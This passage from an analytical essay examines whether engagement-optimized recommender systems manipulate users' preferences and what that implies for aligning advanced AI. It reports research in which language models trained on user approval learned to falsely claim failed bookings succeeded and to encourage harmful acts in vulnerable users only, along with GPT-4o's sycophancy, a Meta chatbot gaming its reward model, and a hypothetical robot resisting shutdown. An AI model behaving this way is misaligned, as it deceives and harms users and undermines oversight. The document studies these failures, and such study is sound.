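| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement, and it shifted people's preferences to the point where their former selves would have slightly disliked what they were watching. The myopic one pushed preferences in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-horizon system kept people much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues describe the result as "slightly lower engagement", but engagement was about 30% lower, and few companies would call that slight. The penalized system's high total is unsurprising, because the researchers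 trained it to maximize that total.

The researchers simulated all the users and designed them so that a recommender would benefit from manipulating them. The users chose less randomly when their preferences fell in certain regions, which rewarded the recommender for shifting their preferences there. The experiment therefore shows that a long-horizon system can exploit such an opportunity, but not that the opportunity exists with real people.

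A platform would also have to rely on the learned model of its users, which badly underestimated the harm from the unpenalized system. When the researchers trained recommenders on that model, it estimated the unpenalized system's total at 7.17, more than double the true 3.36. Its estimate for the penalized system was close, at 15.15 against a true 15.52, and it ranked the two systems correctly.

Keeping preferences near a baseline is not the same as avoiding manipulation, because people often hope that what they read will change them. A penalty on unfamiliar tastes would count against a feed that taught someone to love jazz. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that knowing what caused a shift in preferences isn't enough to tell whether it was welcome. To judge that, a designer needs to know people's meta-preferences, or their preferences about their own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure,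 for instance, likes a film but wishes they didn't. This approach fits the definition that Stray and colleagues use, in which manipulation means unwanted changes in attitude or behavior, even unintended ones. Others reserve the word for influence that bypasses a person's judgment. Neither definition is easy to turn into a metric, and a feed that can change preferences might change meta-preferences too.

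### Do deployed systems do this?

Some people who take AI risk seriously were skeptical of Russell's claim. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described but doubted that existing ones did. zdgroff argued that making people more predictable is hard, and that any benefit from doing so should be tiny compared with the benefit of showing them what they already like to click.

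A commenter in the same discussion offered a simpler explanation: people click on extreme political content, so a click-maximizing algorithm shows them more of it, which radicalizes them as a side effect. In the 11-visit example, if item B earned 0.35 clicks on the first visit instead of 0.25, a myopic ranker would choose it for the immediate click, and the person would change anyway. To distinguish the two explanations, the commenter suggested giving an algorithm a choice between an item people are likely to click and one that fewer people click but that polarizes those who do. On Russell's account, the algorithm may choose the second.

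The remedy depends on which explanation is right, though the person who becomes more radical may not care. Making a system myopic removes its incentive to change people for later gain, but doesn't address content that is popular now and harmful later.

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, was even more skeptical. In posts on the Alignment Forum from around 2021, Shah reviewed widely read arguments that recommenders cause addiction or filter bubbles and found them unconvincing. Shah gave little weight to armchair theories about technologies that billions of people use, and thought that even medium-quality data should override them. The data Shah had seen did not support the worry. Shah also would not defer to specialists who saw a problem, suspecting that they had entered the field because of the same weak arguments.

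Stray's position is closer to Shah's than to Russell's. In an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?* (2021), Stray said the filter-bubble idea was plausible but seemed false. People who got most of their news from social media were no more polarized than others, and American polarization was rising fastest among older people, who use the internet less. When researchers paid Americans to leave Facebook for several weeks, their views on issues became slightly less polarized. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left became more hostile to other ethnic groups, apparently because their offline circles were less diverse than their feeds.

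But Stray does not dismiss preference shifts. The 2022 synthesis notes that several simulations, built in different ways, all produced polarizing shifts, so the effect could be robust. It calls the real-world evidence mixed and the causal effect of recommenders on preferences a major open problem. Many studies could not have detected such an effect. Some, for example, used bots, whose preferences never change, to watch videos on a fixed topic.

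The best new evidence comes from a 2023 experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). About 5,000 active American users were randomly assigned to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their opinions moved to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Partisanship and affective polarization did not detectably change.

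Switching the algorithm off had little effect. While using it, people had followed conservative activist accounts, whose posts kept appearing in their chronological feeds. This may help explain why the 2020 Meta experiments found no political effects from switching people to chronological feeds.

It is now hard to deny that feeds affect political opinions. But the experiment doesn't support Russell's mechanism in particular. A myopic ranker that promoted whatever was getting clicks could have had the same effect, and moving to the right isn't the same as becoming more extreme or predictable. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of engagement from that of everything else in X's formula.

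*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports another field experiment, in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what people did, and the recommender learned from that behavior and gave them a different mix of content. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended, which the researchers attribute largely to the recommender's adaptation, not to persuasion or novelty. Someone looking only at clicks might have mistaken this change in the system for a change in people's tastes.

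None of these experiments tests whether a deployed long-horizon system gives up clicks now to make people more profitable later. Outsiders would struggle to run that test because, as *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes, experiments on real platforms tend to be short and subject to company policies, while simulations depend on their assumptions. A company could test its own system, but outsiders would learn the result only if the company released it.

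### Changing attitudes on purpose

Stray has argued that platforms may need to influence people deliberately. In *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (2021), he writes that social media does not seem to be a primary driver of country-level polarization but could still be a useful place to intervene. The goal is "conflict transformation", a peacebuilding idea that treats conflict as a normal part of how societies change and tries to make it more constructive. Stray told Hendrix that democracy is an example because people vote instead of fighting.

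The paper considers changes to moderation, ranking and the user interface. Simply showing people more from the other side can make polarization worse, so Stray suggests choosing material that is civil as well as diverse. In one interface experiment, people were more willing to click a "respect" button than a "like" button on good arguments they disagreed with. Stray doubted that any single idea would work everywhere, and nobody had tested these interventions at scale. Platforms should therefore keep measuring polarization and might eventually have to include it in the ranking objective. Otherwise an algorithm could learn to get people involved by stoking division, as some politicians have.

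Such a ranker would choose items partly for their later effect on users, which is what makes the long-horizon system in Russell's argument alarming. Stray acknowledged that this was a scary thought, but said "there's nothing illegitimate, per se, about trying to influence people", since education and public health do it too. Platforms also affect conflict whether or not they take those effects into account.

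That is a good reply to the idea that platforms should have no influence, but it doesn't show which influence is acceptable. That depends partly on the method, because a civil argument from an opponent gives people something to judge, while quietly hiding a dispute does not. It also depends on the goal. Stray wants people to keep disagreeing but with less contempt, and *Bridging Systems*, which adopts his idea, says that reducing division does not mean "making everyone believe the same things". A feeling thermometer is a crude measure of this goal, because the gap between people's ratings of the two sides can shrink when they understand their opponents better or when they lose faith in their own side, as may have happened in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where the shifts were small.

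Hendrix raised two objections. The first was that a defender of free speech might call the plan an "algorithmic nanny state". Stray replied that liberty is a real value but has to be balanced against others, including a working democracy. The second was that critics say worrying about polarization distracts from racial injustice and attacks on democracy. Stray accepted most of that description but argued for a "just peace", which deals with the injustices behind a conflict as well as the fighting. Some will still find this too even-handed, because if one side is mainly responsible for the danger, lowering everyone's anger could weaken the people trying to stop it. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, which Stray wrote with Iyer and Puig Larrauri, partly addresses this concern by separating destructive conflict from the constructive kind that a platform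 should leave room for, though someone still has to decide which is which.

Stray does not think a few executives and engineers should make that decision. He has proposed that companies publish something like court proceedings for changes to their ranking, setting out their goals, the data they had and the reasons for their choices. The 2022 synthesis also discusses user panels and citizens' assemblies. Both would still require judgment, because somebody must choose what the assembly votes on, whose votes count and which rights no majority can override.

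## What recommenders can teach about more advanced AI

Stray compared recommenders with more advanced AI only briefly in his 2020 Partnership on AI post, in two paragraphs on narrow alignment near the end. The argument has four steps:

1. The more powerful and autonomous an AI system becomes, the more it matters that people give it the right goal. Stray compares such machines to a genie that grants wishes too literally. He calls alignment a major unsolved problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person.
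2. The builders of today's specialized systems also have to express the right goal in a form that a machine can use. They began with obvious metrics, such as engagement for feeds and efficiency for work schedules, which had harmful side effects.
3. Their problem seems much easier than aligning AGI, because they can learn from how existing systems behave in the real world.
4. Narrow alignment is therefore worth working on for its own sake, and it "may also give us critical insight into the general alignment problem".

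The last claim is modest, since Stray wrote "may" and promised insight rather than a solution. Someone who thinks AGI will never arrive could reject it and still accept his other claims.

The third step is also in tension with the fourth. Narrow alignment is easier because people can watch a system fail and then fix it. They might not get that chance with a much more capable system, which could do serious damage before anyone noticed or prevent people from correcting it. Fixing failures as they appear, the method that works best on feeds, may therefore transfer worst to more advanced AI. Knowledge of which proxies fail, and how, seems more likely to carry over.

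### The stronger case for spillover

A year earlier, *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, by Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, had made a much bolder case to effective altruists, who look for the problems where extra effort does the most good. Vendrov and Nixon later wrote *What are you optimizing for?* with Stray, although their employer kept their names off early versions.

Vendrov and Nixon argued that aligning recommenders and aligning more advanced AI share technical subproblems. Both kinds of system, for instance, have to learn complicated goals from limited human feedback, and should be able to explain their choices and ask people what they want. Both also need to withstand attack. Intelligence agencies and marketers constantly try to manipulate large feeds, which is a harsher test than a company's own security team could run. Because so many people use recommenders, researchers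 would quickly find out which ideas work.

Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1–10% of the AGI alignment problem. The careers organization 80,000 Hours had estimated that doubling the effort on AI safety, then about $10 million a year, would reduce AI risk by about 1%. Vendrov and Nixon took 1–10% of that, which gave a 0.01–0.1% reduction in AI risk from aligning recommenders. Vendrov added that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything", and the two could imagine the true share of the problem being as low as 0.1% or as high as 90%. That range is too wide to show whether the work is a good use of an AGI researcher's time.

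They also saw how the work could backfire. People who came to trust well-aligned feeds might hand more decisions to AI, even if the methods used to align those feeds stopped working above some level of capability. A company could also use the methods for reducing anger in a feed to increase it.

Researchers have since made progress on several of these subproblems, but mostly by working on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rather than on recommenders. Stray and colleagues have also borrowed an idea from broader AI alignment research, inverse reward design, for use in recommenders.

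### What would count as aligned?

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender commented under the post that they didn't understand the question of why recommenders aren't already aligned. The engineer argued that the systems were already aligned in a basic sense, because people would certainly prefer Netflix's or YouTube's suggestions to random ones. They added that without a way to measure alignment, nobody could tell whether it was improving.

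Other commenters proposed standards for alignment. One, who had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they took up too much time, suggested calling a system aligned if its existence makes users better off. Another proposed comparing how much people felt Netflix improved their lives with how strongly autoplay kept them watching. The engineer replied that Netflix earns its money from subscriptions, not viewing time. If it recommended the uplifting documentaries that people say they want, and more subscribers then canceled, it would be unclear what they really preferred.

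Subscriptions are a better proxy than viewing time, because people who regret the time they spend on a service can cancel. But subscriptions don't measure effects on anyone other than the subscriber, and most social media is free. If researchers can't agree on how to measure alignment for a service that suggests films, they have no finished method to pass on to people working on AGI. The difficulty of agreeing on a measure also supports Stray's view that choosing the metric is itself a hard problem.

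### Shah's doubts about spillover

Shah, who also doubted the evidence that recommenders cause harm, thought that anyone who wants to align AGI should work on that directly. The necessary skills overlap, so few people would be suited only to recommenders. He also saw a basic difference between the problems, because he thought the core of AI alignment is that a system acts deliberately and makes plans in new situations, which recommenders don't do.

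One of the post's authors replied that a small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning and could carry out new sequences of actions toward an objective. Shah answered that most such systems are better understood as repeating what worked in the past, with possible exceptions such as the game-playing program AlphaZero. Shah's argument was stronger, since most deployed recommenders were still myopic in 2022.

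Shah also described how a well-meant reform could go wrong. A platform might collect a few thousand considered judgments from users, train a model to predict such judgments, and rank posts by its predictions. The model could give high scores to terrible content that its training examples never covered, such as posts encouraging suicide. Shah meant this as a reason for caution about changing recommenders, but it is also a small-scale version of a problem that alignment researchers study in advanced AI.

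This is all consistent with Stray's modest conclusion. Shah accepted that recommenders' huge scale could justify working on them, and he liked Stray's depolarization paper as an example of such work.

### Where the comparison holds

The table compares recommenders with advanced agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

| Feature | Recommenders | Advanced agents |
|---|---|---|
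| Proxy objective | Predicted clicks, replies, survey answers and so on | Scores from users, paid raters or automatic checks |
| Feedback from users | Constant, mostly from behavior | Common for chatbots, less so for agents that work alone |
| Effects on users | Come from choosing among items that others made | Come from anything the system writes or does |
| Many stakeholders | Users, creators, the company and the public | The same, plus anyone its actions affect |
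| Planning | Mostly limited to the next response | Can make long plans in new situations |
| Deception | Can promote a false story but makes no statements of its own | Can lie, including about its own actions |
| Resistance to correction | None from the software, though the company may resist | Possible if correction would interfere with its goal |

Several people have pointed out the similarities in the upper rows. Stray makes the comparison about proxies. Shirali adds that designers of both recommenders and language models often misread feedback by assuming that people's preferences are consistent, so that whatever people choose or approve of must be good for them. Stray, Vendrov and their coauthors stress the number of stakeholders, who may include people who never use the system. For example, navigation software can send heavy traffic through a quiet neighborhood.

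Shah distinguishes more advanced AI from recommenders by its ability to plan, and resistance to correction follows from planning. Russell's standard example is a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so a robot that plans ahead has a reason to stop them. A feed-ranking formula has no such reason and couldn't act on one. Facebook was slow to extend a fix to its formula, but that was because Zuckerberg was reluctant.

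Recommenders are a good place to study how people choose goals for AI systems and how companies defend bad goals. They offer much less evidence about whether people could keep control of a system that can plan and deceive.

### Lying to please

Stray moved closer to advanced AI in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023). Despite its title, the article is about recommenders that choose reports for intelligence analysts. If such a system learns from clicks, it may show analysts more reports that fit their beliefs, and their clicks will then seem to confirm its choices. Stray also describes a slower feedback loop. Analysts' conclusions influence what evidence agencies collect, so a biased recommender could eventually bias that evidence.

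Stray's solution adapts the survey method that social media platforms use. People would rate a sample of the system's output against the intelligence agencies' existing standards for rigor. He notes that this could make the system as unbiased as a careful human analyst, but no better.

The article's boldest claim is a forecast that, as advanced AI systems get better at long-term planning, "they will influence users to achieve programmed engagement objectives ...". Stray imagines a recommender that shows someone conflicting news reports until they give up on finding the truth, and then offers a conspiracy theory that explains everything. The forecast is much stronger than the 2020 wording, which used "may". It is based on simulations and reasoning about incentives, and the article contains no experiment and no example of an AI that lies. Stray admits that it is hard to tell how far real recommenders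 change people's preferences.

A year later, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea on language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Micah Carroll had earlier led the study on penalizing preference shifts. The researchers themselves compare language models to recommenders, since companies can train both on feedback from real or simulated users and have similar commercial reasons to maximize user satisfaction.

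The researchers started with a small model from Meta that already had safety training. It talked with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave its answers a thumbs up or down. They trained the model on those ratings and repeated the process. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and reacted badly when they heard about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted to hear that these were fine.

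When only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy scenario would reward harmful encouragement, the model also learned to identify those users from their descriptions, encourage them harmfully, and treat the others normally. A calculation with made-up approval rates shows why training favors this.

| Behavior | Approval from 98% of users | Approval from vulnerable 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
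| Good advice for everyone | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.692 |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.116 |
| Harmful advice for the 2% only | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.704 |

Targeting the vulnerable users earns the most approval, but it raises the average so little that a company watching that figure might not notice.

Standard tests for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and toxicity also often failed to detect the problem. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the trained model stopped lying and began talking users out of the booking instead.

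These results weaken part of Shah's objection. The researchers rewarded the model over only one or two exchanges. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behavior didn't increase significantly. A system can therefore learn to deceive people by repeating what earned approval, without a long-term plan. But the researchers learned this by studying language models, which fits Shah's advice to work on advanced AI directly.

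The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers designed so that harmful answers would earn approval. They describe one of the four scenarios as unrealistic. They showed that ordinary training will lead a model to find and exploit such users if they exist, and it seems likely that at least a few do.

### When a company trained on thumbs-up clicks

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced their anger and doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

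OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched anyway. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it three days later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

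OpenAI doesn't mention recommenders, but the episode closely resembles the failures of early feeds. The company added thumbs-up clicks, an easily measured sign of approval, to the objective, then judged the result partly by the same sign in a short trial. The reversal also supports Stray's point about learning from deployed systems, since people noticed the problem within days and the company could restore the old model in about 24 hours. But this account is OpenAI's own early assessment, and because the company changed several things at once, outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed to the problem.

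### Chatbots optimized for engagement

Meta has made engagement the explicit goal of a chatbot. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a model trained on annotators' judgments of which reply was more engaging. Meta also predicted whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, and used those predictions to select training examples. Feeds use much the same kinds of prediction to rank posts.

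In seven-day trials, seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth. The exception was version 12, which reduced engagement even though Meta's reward model scored its replies higher more than 70% of the time. The chat model had learned to get high scores from the reward model instead of satisfying users, a mild form of the failure that Shah had imagined for recommenders. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

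Meta caught this mistake because engagement fell. A version that kept people talking so much that their sleep or friendships suffered could have passed the same trial. Meta also tracked other qualities, such as safety and preachiness, but a week gave users little time to come to regret their use.

### Is approval really to blame?

Sycophancy in chatbots may be comparable to clickbait in recommender systems. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimized for well-being, describes sycophancy as a predictable result of rewarding affirmation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward the answers that people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that more of this optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers the model already gives.

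The newest evidence suggests that much of the sycophancy in language models arises before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After learning from example conversations, but before training on preferences, every model already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

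These were small models, and none learned from live users' clicks, so the results don't rule out OpenAI's thumbs-up reward as a cause of flattery. The example conversations might also reflect earlier preference training if developers used existing chatbots to write them. Even so, the finding limits the analogy with recommenders. Changing the weights in a feed's formula immediately changes what it shows, whereas a chatbot may have learned to flatter from its examples before anyone chose a reward. If so, picking the right metric, Stray's main advice in 2020, would solve less of the problem.

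### Stray on the influence of advanced AI

Stray's recent work on AI beyond recommenders is mostly about politics. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) predicts that AI systems will soon be people's main source of information about the world and will inevitably influence politics. He calls this "a dangerous state of affairs", and the danger he describes is about who or what shapes public opinion. His case for working on it, like his case for narrow alignment, doesn't depend on whether AI could cause human extinction.

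In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (May 2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues proposed a definition of neutrality for AI systems and had large numbers of people evaluate AI answers. Balancing approval across political groups should make it harder for a system to succeed by pleasing only one side. But approval is still a proxy, and a chatbot trained to maximize it might learn to tell each side what it wants to hear.
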